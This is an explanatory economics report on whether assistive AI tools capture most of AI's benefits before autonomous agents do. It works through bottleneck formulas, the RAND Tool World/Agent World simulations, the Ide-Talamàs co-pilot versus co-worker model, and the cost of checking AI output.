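# Do assistive AI tools capture most of the benefits before autonomous agents arrive?

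## Assistants, supervised agents and autonomous agents

Economists call it augmentation when AI helps a worker do more, and automation when AI does a piece of work with no person involved. Both have economic value, but they differ in risk and in how much work they leave for people. Firms and governments have less reason to hurry towards systems that act without supervision if augmentation already delivers most of AI's benefits, but the incentive to remove people from the work will be strong if most of the gain depends on doing so.

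Much of the AI in use in late 2026 falls between these two, because it carries out long stretches of work while somebody watches. This report therefore distinguishes three kinds of use by who does the work and when a person checks it. In *assistance*, or copilot use, a person does the work and the AI suggests, drafts or explains. A *supervised agent* carries out several steps itself while a person directs it and checks the results along the way. An *autonomous agent* finishes a task without a person stepping in, though somebody may check the output at the end. Checking means that a person judges whether AI output is good enough to use; many papers call this verification.

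### One report, three ways of working

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist whose job has five steps: defining a business question, finding the data, building the analysis, drafting a report and presenting it. The question might be why customers cancel their subscriptions.

An analyst with an AI assistant carries out all five steps personally, and the AI's output has no effect until the analyst uses it. For example, the AI proposes a database query, and the analyst reads, corrects and runs it. Later, the AI suggests wording for a paragraph, which the analyst keeps or deletes.

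With a supervised agent, the analyst describes what the report needs, and the agent queries the database, reads the error messages, tries again and returns a first table. The analyst notices that the agent has counted paused accounts as cancellations and corrects it, and the agent continues. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines this division of labour in about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70 percent of the decisions on what to do but only 20 percent of those on how to do it, and the agent took around ten actions per instruction.

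An autonomous agent gets the question and returns a finished draft. If it has miscounted the paused accounts, the mistake is in every chart, and the analyst can catch it only by checking the draft. Demirer and colleagues use the term "chain" for a series of AI steps that a person checks only at the end. In their terms, the AI has automated the data search and the analysis, because nobody reviews the output before the next AI step uses it, but the drafting is augmented, because a person verifies the draft. The same model doing the same step can therefore count as automation or augmentation, depending on whether a person checks its output.

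Autonomy in this sense always applies to a particular stretch of work. Our analyst still chooses the question and presents the findings, so the job as a whole is partially automated, meaning that AI does part of it and people do the rest. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) treats automation as a continuum from human-only production to full automation.

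Supervised and autonomous agents are harder to tell apart than these examples suggest. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users switch to full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for beginners. Users who watch the work and step in when it goes wrong are supervising the agent even if they don't approve its actions, whereas clicking "approve" without reading arguably isn't supervision.

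### What "autonomous" can mean

Writers on AI use the word "autonomous" for at least three properties: what a system can do alone, what its owners permit it to do alone, and whether it pursues goals of its own. These properties can vary independently.

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) rate what an AI agent can do separately from what it is allowed to do. They compare this to human organisations, where an employee may be able to do something but still need a signature first. The capability rating sets an upper bound, and a judgement about risk and reversibility determines how much of that capability the agent may use. Their permission scale runs from "hands on", where a person calls the AI for single tasks, to "mind off", where people only set policies. They expect most business applications to stay at or below the middle level, where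 an agent acts under supervision.

Product design also determines how much an agent is permitted to do on its own. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that handles the same research request at five levels of autonomy, using the same model and tools each time. At the lowest level, the user plans the work and the agent offers search terms and summaries; at the highest, the user only observes. The agent is equally capable at every level. Conversely, a program that does sums in the background all day without supervision is highly autonomous but very limited.

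Some evidence suggests that permission lags behind ability. Anthropic found that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases. If it came from ability alone, we would expect a jump with each release, so users' growing trust and ambition probably played a part.

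The third meaning of "autonomous" comes from philosophy. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) starts from the word's Greek root, giving oneself the law, and reserves the top of its scale for systems that can develop their own objectives. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) instead treats a system as autonomous when no one retains authority over its pursuit of its goals, wherever those goals came from. By that definition, an agent that works alone all night on the cancellations report is not autonomous so long as its owner can revoke the task.

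These differences explain some disagreements. Agents that finish tasks unattended are common commercial products, but *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, describes fully autonomous agents as not yet in operation. That makes sense on a stricter scale, such as the one in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), where full autonomy means performing all tasks without oversight or control. Economic models mostly concern ability and permission. An autonomous agent, as defined above, is one that people have actually left to finish a task, whether or not it has aims of its own.

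Autonomous agents are usually considered riskier than assistants because their errors are actions, sometimes irreversible ones, rather than bad advice that a person can still reject. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that greater autonomy can leave people fewer chances to review what the system is doing. Feng and colleagues note that it also makes accountability harder to trace.

### From code completion to agents

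Programmers were the first to get all three kinds of tool. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) dates the sequence from the original announcements. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, previewed Copilot in June 2021. Copilot proposed lines or whole functions, which the programmer accepted or ignored. ChatGPT added conversation in November 2022. At that time, neither could run a test or open a second file unprompted.

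In 2023, some open-source projects tried to turn chat models into agents by running them in a loop with access to files, but the models were not good enough. On SWE-bench, which tests models on real bug reports and the code they concern, the best model of late 2023 resolved 1.96 percent of tasks. By May 2025, the leading score on a human-validated version was above 70 percent. Mass-market agents appeared in the code editors Cursor and Windsurf in November 2024, in Copilot in February 2025, and with the general release of Claude Code and the launch of OpenAI's Codex agent in May 2025. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) divides this history into autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents, each of which raised coding activity by a different amount.

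Programmers adopted coding agents quickly. OpenAI reported more than 5 million weekly Codex users in June 2026, according to *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026). In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 12,794 projects begun after August 2025 for files and signatures left by coding agents. They found such traces in about 72 percent, compared with 26 percent of older projects. Many of the new projects are themselves AI tools, whose makers are presumably keener on agents than most programmers, but the researchers also saw strong signs that some agent use goes undetected. The traces also don't show how closely anyone supervised the agents.

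Outside software, agents are less common. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), 40 percent of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said that their employer was scaling up agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its business customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Most employers also supervise agents closely, according to a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and technology professionals reported in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026). Researchers can therefore look back at what assistive tools delivered in software before agents arrived, but for most other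 occupations they still have to forecast it.

### The human bottleneck

As long as people do part of a job, that part limits the total gain, however fast the rest becomes. Economists call such a part a bottleneck or a weak link. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that we each have access to 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. For example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

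A short formula captures the point. Let the whole job take one unit of time, and let AI speed up a share p of it by a factor s. That share now takes p/s, the rest still takes 1 − p, and the job as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p) but never passes it. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists have used since 1967 to work out how much extra processors can speed up a program. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies it to people working with AI.

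Suppose the cancellations report takes 40 hours and AI can speed up 32 of them, so p = 0.8. If AI works four times as fast as the analyst, those 32 hours become 8, the total falls to 16, and the analyst is 2.5 times as productive. Even if AI does its share instantly, the other 8 hours remain, so the gain can't exceed fivefold.

| Speed-up of AI's share (s) | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
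| 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 16.8 |
| unlimited | 2 | 5 | 20 |

The columns matter more for autonomy than the rows do. Raising AI's share of the job from 80 to 95 percent (p = 0.8 to p = 0.95) makes little difference if AI only doubles the speed of that work, but it more than triples the total gain if AI is a hundred times as fast.

Real jobs are less uniform, and *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives a general version in which each part speeds up by its own factor. Suppose each of the analyst's five steps takes 8 hours, and AI makes the data search 4 times faster, the analysis 10 times and the drafting 5 times, but does not speed up the choice of question or the presentation. The report then takes 20.4 hours, slightly more than half the original 40, and the two unchanged steps account for 16 of the 20.4 hours.

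AI also creates new work for people. Liang lists four kinds: specifying what they want, breaking the task into pieces, checking the output and correcting it. If this work adds 4 hours to the 8 the analyst already had to spend, the ceiling drops from 5 to about 3.3. An autonomous agent can raise the ceiling again by reducing the checking, if its work is good enough to go unchecked.

The formula assumes that the analyst produces the same report as before, with the same amount of each part. In practice people adjust. They might run many more analyses, now that each takes less time, and put less work into the presentation. How far they can adjust depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Well below 1, each is of little use without the other. At very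 high values, they are interchangeable.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models economic growth with an elasticity of substitution below 1 between tasks, so total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite. Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort in software. With that estimate in Jones and Tonetti's formula, and AI effort A and human effort H as the only two inputs, output is (A⁻³ + H⁻³)^(−1/3). Starting from equal amounts of both, doubling AI effort raises output by about 21 percent, and unlimited AI effort raises it by 26 percent. This is a toy calculation, but it shows how early the gains can run out while the human contribution stays fixed. To raise output by more than 26 percent, AI would have to take over some of what counted as human effort.

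### Four questions

Whether assistants capture most of the benefits before autonomous agents arrive depends partly on how much of the total gain they could capture in principle with people still in the work. It also depends on how much of that share they actually capture before users move on to agents. This is an empirical question, since firms may adopt assistants slowly or use them badly.

Assistance also affects demand for autonomous agents. A firm that has already gained a great deal from assistance may see little point in going further, or it may find that its employees are now the slowest part of the process. Which of these happens depends on the *remaining gain from autonomy*, meaning what a user would still gain by removing the person from work in which AI already assists.

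The last question is what this means for policy and for takeoff, the period in which AI's effects on the economy or on AI research grow from modest to very large. It is especially relevant to the old proposal to build *tool AI*, systems that inform or assist people and do not pursue goals by acting on their own. The more of AI's benefits assistance can capture, the less society would give up by building tool AI instead of autonomous agents.

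## How much of the total gain assistance could capture

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, simulates one economy that uses AI only as a tool and another that also uses autonomous agents. By 2045, the extra output from tools is about 1 percent of the extra output from agents. But the two economies differ in both AI's abilities and its freedom to act, so the figure is hard to interpret. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) keeps AI's abilities the same and varies only its freedom to act. In its model, the share of the total gain that assistance captures depends mostly on how much AI there is per person.

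### Tool World and Agent World

In what Sytsma calls Tool World, AI never replaces a worker or a researcher. In Agent World, AI agents do every task at least as well as people and can copy themselves. Output Y depends on physical capital K, the level of technology T, and labour. All labour in Tool World comes from human workers, H:

Y = K^0.35 × (T × H)^0.65

Agent World adds N agents, each of which does the work of ω people:

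Y = K^0.35 × (T × (H + ωN))^0.65

The formula adds agents to workers, so it treats the two as perfect substitutes. If there are as many agents as workers and each does one person's work (ω = 1), labour doubles and output rises by 57 percent with the same capital. If each agent does the work of ten people, output is nearly five times as high as without agents.

Each year technology, T, grows by λ × R × T^0.45, where R is research effort and λ is a constant chosen so that technology grows by 0.9 percent in the first year, in line with recent American data. Its growth rate is therefore λR / T^0.55, which means ideas get harder to find as technology improves. Once technology has doubled, it takes about 46 percent more research effort to keep it growing at the same rate.

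Tools affect the model only through R, the effective number of researchers. They make each human researcher 10 to 90 percent more productive, so R is at most 1.9 times what it would be without AI. Technology grows by only about 1 percent a year without AI, so even the best tools can add no more than about one percentage point to its annual growth. In Agent World, R is the number of human researchers plus the number of AI researchers, with each AI researcher counted as 1 to 20 people. The number of AI researchers has no fixed limit.

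The number of agents depends on computing hardware. The economy spends between 0.3 and 10 percent of its output on hardware each year, and each unit of hardware supports χ agents. Hardware prices fall by 15 percent a year, so by 2045 a dollar buys about 26 times as much as in 2025. Once agents can copy themselves, which happens between 2026 and 2030, each unit also supports more of them as prices fall:

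χ = χ₀ × (price in 2025 / price now)^η

With η = 1, each unit of hardware supports 26 times as many agents in 2045 as in 2025, and a dollar buys about 670 times as many. With η = 0.1, a dollar buys about 36 times as many.

Sytsma grades these assumptions by how much evidence supports them.

| Assumption | Value or range | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's exponent in production | 0.35 | Well established |
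| Share of output saved and invested | 20–30 percent | Well established |
| Exponent on technology in research | 0.45 | Moderately grounded |
| Yearly fall in hardware prices | 15 percent | Moderately grounded |
| Boost to researchers from tools | 10–90 percent | Weakly grounded |
| Spending on AI hardware | 0.3–10 percent of GDP | Weakly grounded |
| Production work done by one agent (ω) | 1–10 people | Highly speculative |
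| Research done by one agent | 1–20 people | Highly speculative |
| Agents per unit of hardware (χ) | 0.00001–0.01 | Highly speculative |
| Year in which agents can start to copy themselves | 2026–2030 | Pure speculation |
| Response of agent numbers to cheaper hardware (η) | 0.1–1 | Pure speculation |
| Effect of AI researchers on how hard ideas are to find | −0.03 to 0.03 | Pure speculation |

The description of the no-AI economy is therefore based on familiar evidence, while most of the differences in Agent World are guesswork. The report is also inconsistent in places. For example, it gives the upper limit for an agent's research productivity as that of 10 people in one passage and 20 in another.

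### What the simulations show

Each of Sytsma's 1,000 runs of the model covers 2025 to 2045 and uses a different combination of values from these ranges. All the economies start out identical.

| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8 percent | 1.8 percent | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0 percent | 2.0 percent | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8 percent | 4.6 percent | 3.68 |

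Tools add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth and agents add 4.0, so tools capture about 5 percent of the extra growth. Tools add 0.03 to output in 2045 and agents add 2.68, so tools capture about 1 percent of the extra output.

A minority of runs with explosive growth raise the averages for Agent World. In some of them, GDP in 2045 is several orders of magnitude higher than in Tool World. In the median Agent World run, GDP grows 4.6 percent a year and reaches about 1.7 times the no-AI level by 2045. Compared with that run, tools capture about 7 percent of the extra growth and 4 percent of the extra output.

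In about 2 percent of runs, annual growth is higher in Tool World than in Agent World, by around 0.1 percentage points. These runs have inefficient agents and little hardware. The formula for research in Agent World has no term for tools, so human researchers seem to lose their AI tools when agents arrive. This may be why having a few weak agents can be worse than having none.

The size of the growth gap depends most on χ, followed by hardware spending and the research productivity of agents. Changing the value in the last line of the table of assumptions by just 0.01 can also move the gap by one to three percentage points.

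Sytsma also sorts the runs by how much of the research workforce is AI. Agent World grows only slightly faster than Tool World when agents make up less than a quarter of researchers. When they make up at least 90 percent, Agent World has a much larger lead in annual growth by 2045, though different passages of the report put it at more than 15, 25 or 30 percentage points. Sytsma's explanation is that research gets harder as knowledge accumulates, and only an enormous AI workforce can overcome this. On average in these runs, technology growth slows until about 2040 and then recovers.

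Sytsma concludes that an economy that uses agents for only part of its research may miss most of the benefits. But the share of researchers who are AI agents is an outcome of these simulations. It is high in the runs that have the most agents, and those agents also work in production. We therefore can't infer from this pattern what would happen to a country that had plentiful agents but kept half of its research jobs for people.

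### Testing the 1 percent figure

The most obvious omission in Tool World is any productivity gain outside research. If AI helps a customer service agent answer more queries, output does not rise. This is odd, because Sytsma bases the boost to researchers on studies that found productivity gains of 14 to 60 percent across a range of occupations.

As a rough correction, suppose tools also give a one-time 15 percent boost to production efficiency. Tool World's GDP in 2045 is then 1.03 × 1.15 = 1.18 times the no-AI level, and tools capture about 7 percent of the average gain from agents. The table shows the same calculation for other efficiency gains and for the median run, with output in Agent World unchanged.

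| One-off gain in production from tools | Share of the average gain from agents | Share of the median run's gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 percent | 4 percent |
| 15 percent | 7 percent | 26 percent |
| 30 percent | 13 percent | 47 percent |
| 50 percent | 20 percent | 76 percent |

A 15 percent gain across the whole economy would be large, since many jobs involve little work that AI can help with. The last column shows that the answer depends on how much weight one gives the explosive runs. Tools would capture half of the gain in the median run if they made production about 32 percent more efficient, but they would have to more than double efficiency to capture half of the average gain.

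Other assumptions make Agent World look better than it might be in practice. If people and agents are complements, as people and AI seem to be in software, Agent World has a human bottleneck too, and Sytsma accepts that growth would then be significantly lower. The simulations also leave out accidents, misaligned agents, mass unemployment, political resistance and the electricity the agents would need, even though some runs have thousands of agents for every person.

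A more basic problem is that the result partly follows from how the two worlds are defined. Sytsma calls the faster growth of Agent World "unsurprising", because the human population limits Tool World by definition but not Agent World. Tool World also has only narrow AI systems, while Agent World has general AI that matches or beats people at everything. Some of the gap in growth must therefore come from better AI, and the simulations can't separate this from the effect of letting AI work alone. Neither world includes today's supervised agents.

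The simulations show how the gap between the gains from assistance and those from autonomous agents could become very large. If AI can do whatever people do, and hardware becomes cheap enough to run billions of agents, assisting a fixed number of people can't produce comparable gains. The model takes the technology as given, so it doesn't predict whether either condition will hold by 2045.

### What it would cost to forgo agents

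Sytsma also estimates how large Tool World's safety benefits would have to be to offset its lower output. The calculation adds up output from 2025 to 2045, discounted by 8 percent a year, and compares the two economies for planners with different attitudes to risk. A planner who hardly minds risk would need safety benefits worth 2.8 times 2025 GDP, while a very cautious planner would need 1.2 times.

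The cautious planner asks for less, even though the model contains no catastrophes, because much of Agent World's advantage comes from the few runs with explosive growth. A cautious planner gives little weight to a small chance of enormous wealth.

These sums are large but not outlandish. If a catastrophe would cost as much as 100 years of GDP, tools would be worth choosing if they reduced its probability by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. If the difference in growth continues after 2045, the safety benefits would have to be larger, worth 2.4 to 7.7 times GDP on one way of extending the calculation. There is also a strong incentive to hurry, since in the median run, getting agents that can copy themselves one year earlier is worth about 60 percent of GDP.

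Whether tools capture "most of the benefits" depends on the baseline. In the same calculation, Tool World's discounted output would have to be 10 to 23 percent higher, depending on the planner, to match Agent World's. Tool World therefore provides 81 to 91 percent of the value of Agent World, but the economy would have produced nearly all of that without any AI. Someone could accept that tools capture only a few percent of what AI could add and still think the rest isn't worth the risk.

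### The same AI with and without autonomy

In their *Journal of Political Economy* paper, Ide and Talamàs build on a theory of firms that the economist Luis Garicano proposed in 2000. In this theory, firms are organised so that their most knowledgeable people spend time only on problems that others can't solve.

Each person has a level of knowledge z between 0 and 1 and enough time for one piece of work. Every piece of work involves a problem of random difficulty, also between 0 and 1, and a person can solve it if her knowledge exceeds its difficulty. Someone with z = 0.5 therefore completes half of her work unaided. Completed work is worth 1 and uncompleted work is worth nothing.

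*Workers* who get stuck can ask a *solver*, and each question takes a fraction h of the solver's time. Workers get stuck on a share 1 − z of their problems, so one solver can serve 1 / (h × (1 − z)) workers. If h = 0.5 and z = 0.5, the solver can serve four workers. If the solver can solve 90% of problems, the team completes 3.6 pieces of work on average, compared with 2.9 if the same five people worked separately.

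AI in this model turns computing power into agents that all have the same knowledge. A co-pilot can only be a solver, which answers human workers' questions. Autonomous AI can also be a co-worker, which takes on work itself, either alone or with help from a human solver. The AI has the same knowledge in both cases, so any difference in output comes from autonomy.

Output is higher with autonomy because co-pilots leave computing power idle. Every piece of work still needs a human worker, so once everybody who wants AI's help has it, more AI adds nothing. Autonomous agents can use the spare computing power to do more work. Ide and Talamàs assume that there is more computing power than people can use and always more work worth doing. They prove that output is then strictly higher with autonomy, but they leave the size of the difference to future research. In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Talamàs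 (2026) says output rises "significantly more" with autonomous AI but gives no number.

Their formulas allow an estimate for a simple case. Suppose knowledge is spread evenly across the population, h = 0.5, and the AI's knowledge is 0.85. Ide and Talamàs use both values in their illustrations. Suppose also that there are three AI agents for every person. The formulas then give the following results, in units of completed work.

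| | No AI | Co-pilot only | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person | 0.69 | 0.87 | 3.26 |
| Average earnings | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Earnings of the least knowledgeable (z = 0) | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Earnings of someone who knows as much as the AI (z = 0.85) | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Earnings of the most knowledgeable (z = 1) | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 |

Co-pilots raise output by about a quarter, which is substantial, but this is only 7 percent of the gain from autonomous AI.

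### Who gains

Average earnings rise by 26 percent with co-pilots but by only 3 percent with autonomous AI, because nearly all the extra output from autonomy goes to the owners of the computing power. Ide and Talamàs prove that co-pilots maximise total labour income in their model. If "benefits" means earnings from work, assistance therefore provides more of them than autonomy does. People may also own shares in the computing power, or governments may tax its owners, but the model covers neither.

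The difference comes from the price of AI's help. Spare co-pilots have no other use, so competition drives their price to zero and workers keep the whole benefit. An autonomous agent with knowledge of 0.85 can earn 0.85 by working alone, so a firm that wants it to answer questions must pay at least that much.

Co-pilots help the least knowledgeable people most. In the example, someone who could solve nothing alone can complete 85 percent of her work with a co-pilot, and she doesn't have to compete with the AI for it. The most knowledgeable people lose, because the AI gives much of the advice they used to sell. Autonomous AI reverses this by giving the most knowledgeable people a cheap workforce that brings them only the hardest problems, and their earnings rise from 1.58 to 2.00.

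The least knowledgeable also gain slightly from autonomous AI in this example, but only because the AI is so capable. If it knows only as much as an ordinary worker, the best solvers switch to helping AI agents, and the remaining human workers have to get help from less knowledgeable people. When the AI is weak enough, the least knowledgeable are worse off than before. People whose knowledge equals the AI's always lose because they compete with it directly.

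Ide and Talamàs think the difference between AI as a co-pilot and AI as a co-worker explains why studies disagree about who benefits from AI. Garicano's *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) lists experiments with customer service staff, consultants and programmers in which assistants helped the least experienced most. It also lists payroll and vacancy data in which entry-level jobs declined in occupations exposed to AI. The two findings are compatible if the experiments tested co-pilots while employers were using AI as a co-worker.

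This fits the model but does not yet test it. One of the studies that Ide and Talamàs cite found fewer advertisements for low-skilled office jobs after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when AI could do very little work on its own. Employers may have anticipated later systems, or the decline may have had other causes. A proper test would compare similar workers whose AI differs only in its autonomy.

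### When computing power is scarce

The 7 percent figure depends on having three AI agents per person. In the same example, co-pilots need only about 0.23 agents per person to answer every question workers want to ask. If there were only that much AI, all of it would be in use, and co-pilots would capture about 85 percent of the gain from autonomy.

| AI agents per person | Share of the gain from autonomy that co-pilots capture |
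|---|---|
| 0.23 | 85 percent |
| 0.4 | 50 percent |
| 1 | 20 percent |
| 3 | 7 percent |
| 10 | 2 percent |

Assistance therefore captures most of the gain only while there are fewer than about two AI agents for every five people. Other values would change the threshold, but assistance's share would still fall as the supply of AI grows, because the gain from assistance stops growing once people have all the help they can use, while the gain from autonomy keeps growing. The RAND simulations have the same feature. The number of agents in them ranges from less than a tenth of the number of people to thousands of times as many, and this ratio strongly affects how far Agent World gets ahead.

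At the other extreme, there might be more computing power than worthwhile work. Garicano argues that autonomy then matters most for people. As long as computing power is scarce, it has a price, and firms still employ people alongside even very capable autonomous AI. If computing power becomes free, autonomous AI displaces everyone who knows less than it does, and a good enough system may leave nothing for people to do. Co-pilots with the same knowledge would keep people in work and narrow the differences between their wages.

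The location of computing power also matters. In a follow-up on international trade, Ide and Talamàs find that a worldwide restriction on autonomy would reduce both inequality and output. But a region with little computing power of its own can't meaningfully regulate autonomy.

### Agents with a person on call

Unlike the RAND model, this one can represent something close to a supervised agent, an AI that does the work and asks a person for help when it gets stuck. The formula for team size implies that one person can help about 13 agents with a knowledge level of 0.85. With three agents per person, less than a quarter of the population could help them all. A rule that every working agent must have a person on call would therefore preserve more than nine-tenths of the gain from autonomy in the example above. Co-pilots lack the ability to carry out work, but an agent can have that ability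 and still have a person on call.

But this depends on a generous assumption about checking. In Ide and Talamàs's model, agents always detect when they can't solve a problem, and a failure does no harm beyond the lost output. Real agents sometimes return wrong answers that look right. Suppose a person had to spend half a unit of time on every piece of AI work, not only on the problems the AI couldn't solve. One person could then oversee only two agents, so with three agents per person there wouldn't be enough people to check them all.

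## When a firm keeps people in the work and when it hands over whole jobs

Individual firms decide how much checking to pay for. Two papers from 2026 model a firm that wants a fixed amount of work done as cheaply as possible, with opposite results. In Li and colleagues' model, the firm often keeps people in the work because near-perfect accuracy costs too much, while in Demirer and colleagues' model, it hands AI several steps in a row because checking each one costs too much. Neither model includes pressure from competitors.

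### The price of accuracy

Li and colleagues study visual tasks, in which a worker looks at something and classifies it. For example, a zoologist identifies an animal's species, or an airport screener decides whether a bag looks suspicious. The firm chooses how accurate its AI should be and pays

W × (1 − δ × r) + κ

where W is the cost of the task if people do all of it, δ is the share of the task that is visual, r is the share of the visual work that AI takes over, and κ is the cost of building and running the AI. A more accurate system raises both r and κ. The firm stops at partial automation if the next gain in accuracy would cost more than the wages it saves.

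To link accuracy to labour, Li and colleagues measure how much uncertainty the AI removes. A choice among n equally likely options has an uncertainty, or entropy, of ln n. For a zoologist choosing among 500 species, that is 6.2. An AI that narrows the list to 10 equally likely species leaves 2.3, so it has done 63 percent of the work if the zoologist then always finds the right answer. The general formula is

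r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req)

where H_task is the uncertainty at the start, H_AI is what remains after the AI has done its part, and H_req is what remains when a typical worker has finished. Workers make mistakes too, so AI can take over completely (r = 1) without being perfect.

The formula assumes that working time is proportional to the uncertainty a person has to resolve. This idea goes back to experiments in the 1950s, in which people's reaction times rose steadily with the entropy of a choice. Those choices took seconds at most, so they are weak evidence about expert judgement.

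To estimate costs, Li and colleagues trained a vision model under 80 combinations of training images, model size and number of categories. They found steeply diminishing returns. In a task with two categories, a small system takes over 80 percent of the visual work, and one trained on four times as many images with a hundred times as much computation takes over 91 percent. With 500 categories, the same increase raises AI's share from 35 to 75 percent.

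### What one firm would automate

Li and colleagues then apply the model to 420 visual tasks in the American economy. They asked 3,778 people who knew the occupations how often workers make mistakes and how much time each task takes. They used GPT-4o to estimate how many separate judgements and categories each task involves, and researchers reviewed the estimates.

If every firm has to build its own systems, only 10.8 percent of this visual work, measured by pay, is worth automating. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of that and full automation for 2.4. More than 99.99 percent of firms automate nothing, because most firms are small and each system costs about $3.5 million in engineering over five years.

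Suppose each worker does $4,000 worth of a visual task per year. To recover $3.5 million over five years with interest, a firm has to save about $800,000 a year. That requires roughly 200 such workers, even if the AI does all the visual work and costs nothing to run. Few firms have that many people doing the same visual task, but most industries do.

When all firms in a narrowly defined industry share one system, the share worth automating jumps to 96.7 percent. When the whole economy shares it, the share reaches 99.6 percent, of which full automation accounts for 95.8 percentage points. Even then, the work AI takes over makes up less than 4 percent of all American pay, because most work isn't visual.

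Li and colleagues say partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not merely a stage on the way to full automation. Their results support this mainly for firms that build their own systems. When firms share systems, full automation is cheapest for nearly all the visual work they study, except complex tasks. With one system per industry, AI takes over about 24 percent of airport screeners' working time, almost all of it through full automation. It takes over 6 percent of the working time of zoologists, who have to tell hundreds of species apart, all of it through partial automation.

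### Do the results apply to general models?

Developers of general models such as Claude and GPT sell the same system to millions of customers, so the case where firms share a system fits these models better than the one where each firm builds its own. Customers still have to connect the model to their data, test it and maintain the connection. But they don't have to pay for a new model for every task, and coding agents may make the remaining engineering cheaper. The 11 percent figure is therefore probably far too low for work that general models can do.

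Falling prices also push towards fuller automation. Suppose a firm pays $100,000 a year for a task and can reduce the share left to people to x by spending k/x on AI. Halving the human share then doubles the AI bill, which is a simple way to represent steeply rising costs. The total,

100,000 × x + k/x,

is lowest when x = √(k/100,000). If k is $4,000, people keep 20 percent of the work. If AI becomes a hundred times cheaper and k falls to $40, they keep 2 percent. Sharing the system among a hundred firms would have the same effect, because only the ratio between the cost of AI and the wages at stake matters.

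In this toy example people always keep some of the work, but in Li and colleagues' model their share can reach zero, because AI only has to match a typical worker's error rate. The steep cost of getting AI close to perfect accuracy therefore delays full automation but doesn't prevent it if prices keep falling. The model assumes that computing gets cheaper by a factor of 1.22 every year, but its largest fixed cost is engineers' pay, which doesn't fall.

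The link between accuracy and labour is harder to apply to other kinds of work. A zoologist given a shortlist of ten species has a smaller version of the same job, but an analyst given a report with one wrong number has more than a small correction to make, because she first has to find the error. Even for the shortlist, the model includes no time for checking whether the right species is on it.

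### When it pays to check only once

In Demirer and colleagues' model, the main burden of using AI is checking its work. Suppose a job has three steps, and each takes 20 minutes by hand. If AI does a step, a person spends ten minutes per attempt telling it what to do and checking the result. Each result is good enough with probability q, and if it isn't, the person tries again. A step therefore takes 1/q attempts on average, or 10/q minutes of human time, and all three take 30/q minutes.

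The person could instead let the AI do all three steps and check only the final result. A check still takes ten minutes, but an attempt succeeds only if every step does, which has probability q³, so the chain takes 10/q³ minutes on average. As a compromise, the person could check after the second step and again after the third, which takes an average of 10/q² + 10/q minutes.

| Success rate per step (q) | Check every step | Check twice | Check once |
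|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 0.6 | 50 | 44 | 46 |
| 0.7 | 43 | 35 | 29 |
| 0.8 | 38 | 28 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 33 | 23 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

At q = 0.9, separate checks take 33 minutes and a single chain takes 14. At q = 0.5, separate checks take 60 minutes and the chain takes 80. The two take the same time when q² = 1/3, or q ≈ 0.58. Because the firm can also check twice, it doesn't switch to the full chain until q reaches about 0.62.

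Longer chains need more reliable AI. For a ten-step job, checking once at the end beats checking after every step when q, the chance that the AI gets a step right, is above about 0.77. For a hundred steps, the threshold is about 0.95.

The table also shows how much time a firm loses by requiring a check after every step. Even with perfect AI, three checks take 30 minutes of people's time, whereas a single check takes ten. By q = 0.9, switching to autonomy would save more than half of the time people still spend on the job.

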